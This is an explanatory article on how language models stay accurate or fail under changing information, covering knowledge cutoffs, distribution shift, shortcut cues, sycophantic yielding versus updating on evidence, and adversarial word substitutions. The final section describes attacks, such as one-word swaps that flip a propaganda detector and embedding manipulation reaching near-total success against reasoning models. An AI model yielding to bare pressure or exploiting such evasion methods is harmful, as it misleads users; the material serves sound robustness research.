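# Robustness and adaptability of language models in changing information environments

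## What do robustness and adaptability mean for a language model?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people use them to answer questions, check claims and follow the news. Developers train these models on text collected up to a certain date. Users then ask about later events, paste in documents from unfamiliar sources, and sometimes pass on text written to mislead. Robustness is how well a model stays accurate under these conditions. Adaptability is how well it revises an answer when reliable new information warrants it.

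Kumar and Mishra (2025) point out in *Robustness in Large Language Models* that studies define robustness differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Their own definition includes safety and fairness as well as accuracy. Accuracy matters most for questions about changing information, and it also has an exact definition.

### Where a model's knowledge comes from

Most of what a model can state comes from pretraining. The developer has the model predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for that model. Models learn facts gradually. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual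 Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that each encounter with a fact raises the probability the model gives it, and that forgetting during later training reduces the gain. A model therefore probably learns a fact only weakly if it appears in just a few documents. What a model can state from its weights, without a source in its input, is usually called parametric knowledge.

Fine-tuning follows pretraining and is a shorter round of training on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It changes the same weights and mostly shapes how the model responds.

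The context is the text placed before the model when it answers: the question, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents that a search tool has fetched. The model turns this text into activations, temporary internal values that, as *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) explains, keep the information available for a new question without changing the weights. One can therefore give a model a new fact either by retraining it or by putting the fact in the context. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) considers the extreme case in which the context holds all the necessary knowledge, and states that the model must then give priority to the context wherever it disagrees with the weights. Such a model is easy to update, but it will also follow a false document when its weights hold the correct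 fact.

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data include little or no text. Developers often publish a single date, but the data rarely stop on one day. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026, while the company's training summary describes web crawls up to about May 2026 and some data from as late as August. Anthropic's model page *Claude Fable 5.1*, for a model released in September 2026, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from a "training data cutoff", though both fall in June 2026.

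A model's published cutoff date can also mislead. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced the "effective cutoff", the date to which a model's knowledge of a particular resource corresponds. In its example, someone takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, but the model's knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022. One cause of such gaps is that web crawls pick up a lot of older material. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events of 2021–2025 and looked for the dates at which their scores dropped. The score of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, although its declared cutoff was July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, and between those dates it was about three quarters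 of its earlier level. Separate training phases might explain the two drops. Whatever the cause, a model's knowledge can be good for one year, patchy for the next and missing for the one after.

### Expected error and the three kinds of shift

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for the correct answer and $h(x)$ for the model's answer. A distribution $P$ says how probable each pair $(x, y)$ is. Let the loss $\ell$ be 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The expected error of the model on $P$ is then

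$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big],$$

which is just the share of wrong answers one would get over endlessly many draws from $P$. A benchmark estimates this number from a finite sample.

The estimate holds only for $P$, and a ranking of models on $P$ can reverse on data from another distribution. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models fine-tuned for a task clearly beat the large language models of the day on data like the training data, provided there were enough training examples. The large models, using only examples in their context, did better on data from other distributions.

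A distribution shift occurs when the data in use follow a different distribution $Q$. Any joint distribution can be factored in two equivalent ways, $P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)P(x) = P(x \mid y)P(y)$. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies shifts by which of these factors change.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
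| In the inputs (covariate shift) | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | Twitter doubles its length limit, as it did in 2017; posts get longer, but praise is still praise |
| In label frequencies (prior probability shift) | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | False stories become rarer, but read as they did before |
| In the correct answer given the input (concept shift) | $P(y \mid x)$ and $P(x \mid y)$ | Possibly $P(x)$ | A new person takes office, so the same question has a new answer |

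These differ a great deal in how much trouble they cause. A change in label frequencies is the easiest to repair. If the new frequencies are known, Bayes' theorem corrects the old probabilities, a procedure that *Shift Happens* (2021) describes:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

When only the inputs change, the old rule is still correct in principle. But inputs that were rare in training may become common, and the model learned the rule badly for those inputs.

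Concept shift is worse. In February 2024 the European Union adopted 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as its limit for workers. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, whose knowledge cutoff they put at about October 2023, whether workers at that level needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American standards, and its answer included no caveat. The new limit had made that answer out of date without any change in the workers or the question.

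Robustness cannot fix concept shift, in which the right answer to the same input changes. Suppose the right answer to $x$ is A before some date and B after it. A fixed function returns one answer to $x$, so it must be wrong on one side of the date. González and colleagues conclude that a system facing concept shift needs a later phase of learning, in which somebody informs it of the change. A language model can also be informed through its context, because adding a document to the question changes the input. Adaptability is the ability to use either later learning or information in the context.

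### Average error and worst-case error

If the world simply drifts from $P$ to $Q$, the natural measure is the average error under shift:

$$R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big].$$

This is the earlier formula with a new distribution. It suits cases in which nobody is picking inputs in order to defeat the model.

Where somebody is, an average over ordinary inputs is too kind. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave what became the standard alternative. Fix a set $\Delta$ of changes that an attacker may make, and compute

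$$R_{\text{worst}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(h(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker tries every allowed change to each item and keeps the most damaging one before the results are averaged over items. Mądry and colleagues worked with images, where $\delta$ is a slight alteration of the pixels. For text, $x+\delta$ means an edited version, such as one with a synonym swapped in or a phrase cut. The edit must leave the correct answer $y$ unchanged, which is harder to ensure with words than with pixels, since one "not" can make a true sentence false. The set $\Delta$ defines which changes the attacker can make, so a low worst-case error guarantees robustness only to those changes.

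One can also draw the change at random from $\Delta$ and average the error over the draws. For the same set, this average can never exceed the worst-case error and may be much lower. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue for a measure in between, which counts an item as a failure only if more than a chosen fraction of the allowed changes break it, because training against the worst change tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. That compromise seems reasonable for noise, but it is less reassuring against a person who can search for the one change that works.

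### A detector that relies on a cue

Suppose that a detector labels news items as true or false, and that half the items are false. Some cue, say a sensational phrase in the headline, appears in 90% of false items and 10% of true ones. The detector calls an item false exactly when the cue is present. Its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot P(\text{cue} \mid \text{false}) + \tfrac12 \cdot P(\text{no cue} \mid \text{true}) = \tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12(0.9) = 90\%.$$

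The cue is a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label in this dataset but has no stable link to the truth. Kumar and Mishra describe a real case in which models tested on judging whether one sentence contradicts another learn to treat words like "no" and "never" as signs of contradiction.

If headline styles change until the cue is equally common in true and false items, at some rate $q$, accuracy becomes $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = 50\%$, whatever $q$ is. The detector is then no better than guessing, even though no one tried to beat it.

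Now suppose a hostile writer deletes the cue from every false item in the original data and leaves the true items unchanged. The detector then catches no false items, and its accuracy is $\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(0.9) = 45\%$, all of it from true items that it correctly leaves alone. If the writer can only delete the cue from false items, the worst-case error is 55%. If the cue were instead deleted from a random half of the false items, the detector would still catch 45% of all false items, and the error would be 32.5%.

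A change in label frequencies can make a detector's flags less reliable without lowering its accuracy. If false items fall from half of the total to a tenth, and the cue stays as informative as it was at the start, accuracy stays at 90%. But 9% of all items are now false and flagged, and another 9% are true and flagged, so half of the detector's flags are wrong, up from one in ten.

The kind of shift that the change in headline fashion produced depends on what $x$ records. If $x$ records only whether the cue is present, the probability that an item with the cue is false fell from 90% to 50%, which looks like concept shift. If $x$ is the whole article, only the inputs changed, because no claim in it became any truer or falser. A detector that checked the claims could have stayed accurate. Retraining the cue detector gains very little, because after the hostile deletions the best rule it can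 learn from the cue is the reverse of the old one, which scores 55%.

### Resisting and updating

The detector fails because it responds to the wrong thing. A conversational model can also fail by responding too much or too little to what people tell it, and fixing one of these faults may make the other worse. For example, a model that never changes its answers in response to what users say can't be misled by their lies, but it also can't be corrected when it is wrong.

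Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure the two separately. They ask a question, then send a second message. Where the first answer was right, the message is bare pressure: the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. Where the first answer was wrong, a message supplies a note with relevant evidence. This gives two rates:

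$$\text{yielding} = \frac{\text{right answers abandoned under pressure}}{\text{answers right at first}}, \qquad \text{updating} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected on evidence}}{\text{answers wrong at first}}.$$

The ideal is 0% yielding and 100% updating. A model that never changes its answer scores 0% on both, so it would look perfect on a test that measured only yielding. A model that always adopts the most recent claim it was given scores close to 100% on both.

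This problem can occur in real training. When Ma and colleagues used a fact-checking dataset to train Llama 3.1 8B to maintain its answers, yielding fell by 33 percentage points and updating fell by about 50. The model components that drive the two behaviours overlap substantially, which helps explain why suppressing one affects the other. Models also differ in how they balance the two. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o withstood misleading arguments much better than Llama 3.1 8B but accepted fewer valid corrections.

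The conflict can sometimes be avoided. In the same fact-checking test, training Llama on both goals together cut its yielding by 26 points and slightly increased its updating. Tan and colleagues also report gains on both sides from a mix of examples that reward refusal and examples that reward acceptance. But in Ma and colleagues' experiments, joint training failed to improve both rates in seven of sixteen pairings of model and dataset. Their models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the balance may well differ in today's largest systems.

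No fixed degree of stubbornness is right for every source. Suppose a model answers 80% of some class of questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy stays at 80% if it always keeps its answer, and matches the source's if it always defers. Deferring therefore helps when the source is right 95% of the time and hurts when it is right 30% of the time, so the model has to judge the source and the evidence case by case.

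### A changing world, a hostile writer, an unreliable source

When the world changes, a model's answers go out of date without anyone intending it. Average error on the new distribution is the appropriate measure, and the remedy is new information, supplied through the weights or the context. A hostile writer changes the text but not the correct answer, often after studying how the model behaves. Worst-case error is then the better measure, and new facts may not help. A document from an unreliable source, whether in the context or the training data, may be wrong through malice or carelessness, and a model needs both low yielding and high updating to cope with it.

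The cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. A web page reporting that a minister resigned this morning may describe a real event after the model's cutoff, it may be a forgery, or its reporter may have confused two people with the same name. The wording could be identical in all three cases, so the evidence for telling them apart is mostly the page's date, its publisher, and whether independent sources report the same thing.

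## Why do models get worse as the world moves away from their training data?

A model's weights stay fixed after training, while the world and the way people write about it keep changing. Accuracy can then fall because new names appear, because facts change while the old version stays in the weights, or because shortcuts the model learned no longer predict the right answer. Narrow fine-tuning adds a further problem by fitting the model closely to examples that may not resemble what users later send.

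### The early result

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of time in *Mind the Gap* by comparing two 287-million-parameter models with the same design and the same amount of training text. They trained one on documents up to September 2017 and the other on text that included some from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019 that neither had seen in training, so any gap in their performance came from the dates of their training text.

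They measured the gap in perplexity. If a model gives the words that actually occur the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\Big).$$

A perplexity of 22 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better.

| Test text | Control model | Model stopping in 2017 | Increase | Share of control's training text from 2018–2019 |
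|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| News (CustomNews) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The gap is widest where the control model had the most recent text to learn from. The 16% therefore partly reflects how much the control gained, and these figures don't show a fixed rate of decay. But on all three collections the gap also widened as the test months moved further from 2017, and the same happened with German news.

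Larger models got worse in the same way, and a smaller model trained on more recent text could outperform one that was 60% larger. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so their absolute perplexities are only of historical interest.

### New names and changed facts

The older model's performance dropped most on proper nouns and numbers, and its predictions went out of date faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 words that were common in the 2018–2019 news but absent or much rarer in the training text. These included "Ardern", the surname of the politician who became New Zealand's prime minister in late 2017, and "Novichok", the nerve agent. The model's perplexity was about 110 on these words, compared with 22 overall.

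New words are rare, however. These 287 appear 87,636 times and make up roughly 0.7% of the test text, estimated from the average article length. Performance on common nouns fell less steeply, but these nouns are so frequent that they drove the overall trend. Most of the decline therefore came from ordinary words appearing in new combinations.

Context can partly solve the problem of new names. The model's perplexity on the new words was about 695 the first time they appeared in an article. The second time, it was 76 if the first mention was still within the stretch of text the model could use, and above 2,700 if it was not. The model could copy the name from earlier in the article, though copying "Ardern" correctly does not require knowing who she is.

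A changed fact is more troublesome because the model has already learned the old answer. Chang and colleagues found that each encounter with a statement during pretraining raises the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose the training text names a former minister 900 times and her successor 100 times, because the successor took office shortly before the cutoff. A model that reproduced those frequencies would name the former minister nine times out of ten, even though the right answer was in its training text. If the successor took office after the cutoff, the training text would not contain the right answer at all. The names that the 2017 model predicted badly include "Bolsonaro" and "Pompeo", two politicians whose positions changed in 2018–2019.

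The meanings of words can change too. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something positive. A classifier that learned the old usage will then label praise as criticism.

### One model for each year

Lazaridou and colleagues mostly studied one boundary in time. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, compared every pair of years within three large corpora of web text: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC v1 (2013–2024). All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but their makers filtered it differently, so a trend that appears in all three is unlikely to come from one filter.

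The text itself drifted steadily. Documents became longer and easier to compress, and their mix of topics and parts of speech grew less like that of 2013. Thomas and colleagues also turned documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that put texts with similar meanings close together, and tracked their average position each year. Over a single corpus's whole span, this average moved about as far as the distance between DCLM and Nemotron in 2013.

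To see whether this drift matters to a model, they trained a new one from scratch on each year of each corpus. Every model had 411 million parameters and trained on 8.2 billion tokens, so within a corpus only the year of the text varied. Write $L(s,t)$ for the loss on text from year $t$ of the model trained on year $s$. Loss here means the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens that actually came next, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and not the 0-or-1 loss used earlier for right and wrong answers. Some years are easier to predict than others whatever the model, so the raw numbers aren't comparable. Thomas and colleagues therefore subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

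$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t).$$

An excess loss of 0.06 means perplexity is about 6% higher, and 0.15 means it is about 16% higher. Lazaridou and colleagues found the same range of increases, although they calculated perplexity per word.

In all three corpora, the excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the distance between them. A model trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one did worse than a model trained on the later year and tested on the earlier one. Deployed models always operate in the harder direction, because developers can train only on data from the past.

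Thomas and colleagues attribute the asymmetry simply to time running one way. Information theory suggests a more specific reason. If each model had learned its own year's distribution perfectly, the excess loss would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\Delta L(s,t) = \sum_x P_t(x)\,\ln\frac{P_t(x)}{P_s(x)},$$

which generally changes when one swaps $s$ and $t$. Take a name that makes up one word in ten million in the earlier year and one in ten thousand in the later year, and leave everything else alone. Going forward, the name adds about 0.0006 to the loss per word. Going backward, it adds about 0.0001. The earlier model pays heavily each time a word it considered almost impossible turns up, whereas the later model only wastes a little probability on a word that rarely comes.

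Names that fall out of use have the opposite effect. The measured asymmetry therefore suggests that the web gains new material faster than it loses old, which is plausible because a new crawl picks up many old pages.

Some of the drift comes from changes in how the data was collected, not from changes in the world. In all three corpora, the mix of topics changed most in 2017, when Common Crawl expanded its coverage to pages within two links of a million popular domains. The number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two. Thomas and colleagues caution that shifts over time in such data can come from changes in crawling as well as changes in the web. A comparison of 2015 with 2019 includes both effects, and the published losses don't separate them.

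Machine-written text may be another source of drift. According to an automatic detector, the share of such text in FineWeb and Nemotron was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose steeply. But most of the other trends began years earlier, so machine-written text could at most have accelerated them.

The experiment also does not show how much accuracy a large model loses on a given task. Scores do not always fall as the test material gets newer. When Thomas and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on material from different dates, it was worse at matching citations to their sources for later scientific papers, but better at answering questions about later news.

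### What theory can guarantee

Years are a crude measure of distance. A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues relates error to the distance between distributions more generally, and a large literature on adapting models to new domains builds on it. It concerns a classifier $h$ from some class $\mathcal{H}$, which one trains on data from $P$ and uses on data from $Q$. In the notation used above for expected error, the form that *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) gives is

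$$R_Q(h) \;\le\; R_P(h) + \tfrac12\, d(P,Q) + \beta.$$

The first term on the right is the error on the original distribution. The second is a divergence, which *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) defines as

$$d(P,Q) = 2\sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\Pr\nolimits_P[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr\nolimits_Q[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\big|.$$

It is computed from the pair of classifiers in the class whose rate of disagreement differs most between the old data and the new. Estimating it doesn't require knowing any correct answers. The last term is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the class can reach, $\beta = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}}[R_P(h) + R_Q(h)]$.

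The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\beta$. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a new item, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so

$$R_Q(h) \le R_Q(h^*) + \Pr\nolimits_Q[h \neq h^*].$$

The rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on $Q$ exceeds their rate on $P$ by at most $\tfrac12 d(P,Q)$, by the definition of the divergence. On $P$, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most $R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound, since the errors of $h^*$ on $P$ and $Q$ sum to $\beta$.

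The detector that flagged a sensational phrase shows why $\beta$ matters. Suppose half of all items carried the phrase both before and after headline fashions changed, but that after the change it was equally common in true and false items. Any two rules based on the phrase disagree as often as before, so the divergence is zero, and monitoring only how often the phrase appears would not reveal the change. Yet the detector's error rose from 10% to 50%. The combined error of the best rule based on the phrase, $\beta$, is 60%, so the bound is 10% + 0% + 60% = 70%.

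The same term, $\beta$, covers changed facts. Suppose that 4% of questions now have a different answer and that people ask them as often as before. A fixed function must get each of those questions wrong either before or after the change, so $\beta$ is at least 4%. Because $\beta$ is the lowest possible sum of the two errors, $R_Q(h) \ge \beta - R_P(h)$. A model that was perfect before the change must therefore be wrong on at least 4% of questions afterwards, however large the model is. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) makes the general point that a large joint error rules out a good transfer. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that finding out whether the joint error is large usually requires some correct answers from the new distribution.

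Training a model to represent old and new data similarly reduces the divergence between them, but it can make the model's predictions worse. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an image model trained to find such common features, whose lowest achievable combined error on old and new data was much higher than that of an ordinary pretrained network. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses a different gap. Existing corrections account only for differences that the model can capture from the text, so they miss variables that affect the answer but that the model doesn't capture.

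The bound is of little use for predicting a language model's error because it only sets an upper limit, which is often very high. If a hostile writer deletes the sensational phrase from every false item, the three terms are 10%, 45% and 65%, which add up to 120%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Billions of weights can express so many functions that some pair of these functions probably agrees on nearly all old text and disagrees on nearly all new text, which would push the divergence close to its maximum. The bound also doesn't identify which mechanism is responsible for the error. It does show that similar-looking inputs are not enough to keep the error low.

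### Shortcuts that stop working

Real models produce a pattern similar to that of the invented phrase detector. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned models on one dataset and tested them on others, varying the model's size, the length of training, the number of examples and the share of weights that could change. This allowed them to plot accuracy on the shifted data against accuracy on the ordinary data.

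On most pairs of datasets, accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy on unfamiliar data rose together in a straight line. One exception was natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. As models improved on the ordinary test, their accuracy on harder sentence pairs first fell and then recovered, in a V-shaped curve. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models first learned to look for words shared by the two sentences, which helps on ordinary pairs but misleads them on harder ones. In their view, accuracy began to recover once the models had learned more of the actual task.

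Reading comprehension showed a milder form. Accuracy on the harder questions rose slowly until ordinary accuracy passed a turning point, and then rose quickly.

In one case, performance did not recover. As models got better at spotting toxic comments on a public comment platform, they got steadily worse on versions of those comments altered to fool a classifier. The alterations probably removed the cues the models had come to rely on. This is an inference from the shape of the curves, but the phrase detector failed in the same way once a hostile writer deleted its cue.

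### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) found in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* that, for many models of the time, a higher ordinary score generally brought a higher score elsewhere. If this always held, developers could largely ignore shift and work on the ordinary score. The researchers tested more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 sets of questions. The reference set was SQuAD, which asks about Wikipedia passages. The other 15 drew on sources such as Reddit, the *New York Times*, Amazon reviews and medical articles.

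Almost every model did worse on the other datasets than on SQuAD. But among models fine-tuned in the same way, the SQuAD score predicted the average score on the other datasets well. Model architecture and size had little effect on this relation, and two training methods designed to increase robustness had no noticeable effect on it.

To compare models fairly, Awadalla and colleagues used a measure called effective robustness. Let $A_P$ be a model's score on the reference set, $A_Q$ its average score on the others, and $f$ the trend line for fully fine-tuned models. Then

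$$\text{effective robustness} = A_Q - f(A_P).$$

Effective robustness is how much better a model does on shifted data than would be expected from its ordinary score. A model can have high effective robustness and still be mediocre everywhere, so the measure is a poor basis for choosing a model.

Averages over 15 datasets also conceal a lot. On new questions about Wikipedia there was hardly any fall. Yuan and colleagues give a starker example. They trained a model called T5-large to sort Amazon product reviews into positive, negative and neutral, then tried it on other texts:

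| Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (ordinary test) | 91% |
| Film reviews from IMDb | 93% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 75% |
| Tweets | 50% |
| Sentences chosen or written to be difficult | 47% |

One could use these results to call the model either robust or fragile. The IMDb figure slightly overstates its performance because that dataset has no neutral reviews. Yuan and colleagues deliberately favoured datasets that caused large drops in performance for their own benchmark, so its averages reflect severe drops more than typical ones.

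Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) controlled for overall skill in a later study, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models with up to 32 billion parameters on natural language inference, and measured accuracy on the ordinary test and seven shifted ones at many points during training. They predicted each shifted score from the ordinary score, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score to see whether the model did better or worse than expected on that test. Finally, they checked whether these differences rose and fell together across the shifted tests.

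The remainders followed no consistent pattern. For a given pair of tests, they might move together in one model and in opposite directions in another, and larger models were no more consistent. OPT with 30 billion parameters, trained on one such dataset, scored 96% on the ordinary test and 86% on one of the shifted tests, but just under 50% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

These results are compatible with those of Awadalla and colleagues. Better models tend to do better on most datasets, but a model that does better than its general quality would predict on one kind of shifted data may not do so on another. A single shifted test set is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

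Pretraining data seems to determine how a model's performance on one dataset relates to its performance on another. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of pretraining data determined this relation for loss, while model size and even large differences in architecture had little effect. That may explain why Awadalla and colleagues saw so little difference between architectures.

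None of these studies covers the largest models of 2026. Repeating them on newer models is harder because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, models trained on much of the public web may already have seen the "shifted" test sets. For such models, researchers can be sure only of temporal shift, where the test data appeared after training ended.

### Narrow fine-tuning

Models with little or no fine-tuning on SQuAD were exceptions to the trend that Awadalla and colleagues found. They did better on the other datasets than their SQuAD scores would suggest, whether they received only the passage and the question or also a few worked examples in the context. The best fully fine-tuned model beat the best model using examples in its context by more than ten points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

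When Awadalla and colleagues raised the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune GPT-style models from 16 to 1,024, scores on SQuAD rose but effective robustness fell, meaning that accuracy on the other datasets improved less than the gains on SQuAD would lead one to expect.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, examined the same problem using WildChat, a collection of about a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model's answers with those of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts that matched the test, using GPT-4o to judge which answer was better.

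| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity of prompts (1 = identical) | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The overall average loss rate is 73%, meaning that a model loses 73% of its comparisons with a better-matched rival on average. Seegmiller and Preum describe this as a large performance drop, but a model can lose most comparisons by small margins, so the figure does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%.

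The effect of time was small, partly because the matched model trained on prompts from all months up to the test month and so shared much of its training data with the mismatched model. The effect of user group is harder to explain. Prompts from different groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the mismatched model lost twice as often when the mismatch was in group rather than time. This may be partly because heavy users often resent the same template with small changes, so a model trained on their earlier prompts had probably seen near copies of the test prompts. Whatever the cause, the measured distance between two sets of prompts was a poor predictor of how much worse the mismatched model did.

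Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers to questions that have no single correct answer. In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) trained 11 adapters for one model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The training text came from Reddit communities where anyone may ask a question but only members of a particular group, such as Germans, conservatives or women, should answer. They trained most adapters on 10,000 to 20,000 question-answer pairs.

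The German adapter gave ZDF and ARD when prompted for two reputable television news channels, the American one gave CNN and Fox News, and the Middle Eastern one gave Al Jazeera and Al Arabiya. The German and liberal adapters answered yes when asked whether socialism is a viable economic system, and the American and conservative ones answered no. All the adapters used the same underlying model, so training on 20,000 or fewer of these pairs was enough to reverse an answer. But each prompt also contained the community's name, which might shift the answer somewhat on its own.

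OpinionGPT is a demonstration, and Haller and colleagues judged it largely by reading its answers, with some automatic scoring of sentiment. They did not measure loss of accuracy under shift. Reading answers is also an uncertain method. Their summary table lists the adapter for old people as opposing stricter gun laws, but the full answer printed alongside begins with "Yes". The adapter for women answered the same question as if it were Australian, presumably because Australians had written some of the posts.

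## Why do small deliberate changes to the input cause errors?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input made deliberately to cause a model to err. It leaves the model itself unchanged, unlike tampering with the training data. In text, changing one word can be enough. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, describe a small neural network used to detect propaganda techniques in news articles. The network classified a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as using one, with 95% confidence. An attacking program tried 26 rewordings and found that replacing "Despite" with "Given" reversed the decision.

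### Errors close to ordinary inputs

Low error on a distribution $P$ guarantees little about inputs that $P$ almost never produces, many of which differ from ordinary text by only a word or two. In a 24-word sentence where every word has ten acceptable substitutes, there are 276 ways to pick two positions and 100 ways to fill them, so 27,600 variants differ from the original in exactly two words. A detector that classifies 99.9% of these correctly still gets about 28 wrong, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. For a 700-word article, the same calculation gives about 24 million variants and 24,000 errors.

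Many of these errors probably occur because models rely on shortcuts. The detector that looked for a sensational phrase failed as soon as a hostile writer deleted the phrase, and real models rely on many such cues at once. Howe, Zajac and colleagues, in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024), cite research on images, where these cues are called non-robust features. Relying on them improves a model's performance in training but makes the model easier to attack.

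Weak cues can cause errors when somebody changes all of them together. Suppose a model computes a score $\sum_i w_i x_i$ from $n$ numbers, and an attacker may move each number by at most $\varepsilon$. Moving every number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score increases it by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Random noise of the same size raises some terms and lowers others, so its typical effect is only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. If all the weights have the same magnitude, the deliberate change has $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has $n = 150{,}528$, so the ratio is about 388. Neural networks often behave almost linearly over very small changes, so a change too faint for a person to notice can have as much effect as very heavy noise.

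### Why words are harder to search than pixels

Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker who knows a model's weights can use calculus to find the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the error, then change all of them slightly and repeat. Words cannot be changed in such small steps, because there is nothing halfway between "homes" and "houses". Moving in the direction calculus gives usually leads to a point in the model's internal space that corresponds to no word. The attacker has to try real alternatives, and there may be millions of them, as the example of the article shows.

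Text also has no equivalent of invisible noise, as Przybyła and colleagues point out. Readers can see every changed word, and a change may alter the correct answer. Even "Given the hysteria" arguably makes a different point from "Despite the hysteria".

These difficulties slow the search without making the model more robust. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* by letting a simulated attacker directly set the numbers that represent a few tokens inside OpenAI's reasoning models, whereas ordinary users can only choose words. With no limit on those numbers, the attacker's success rate quickly approached 100%.

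### Typing errors, paraphrases and prompt formats

An input can change slightly without any hostile intent. A typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. Even an extra space can produce a very different sequence of tokens, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. A paraphrase replaces many tokens at once, perhaps with a phrasing that was rare in the training text. A change of prompt format, such as different labels, line breaks or order of answer options, alters the tokens around the question but not the question itself. The correct answer stays the same in each case.

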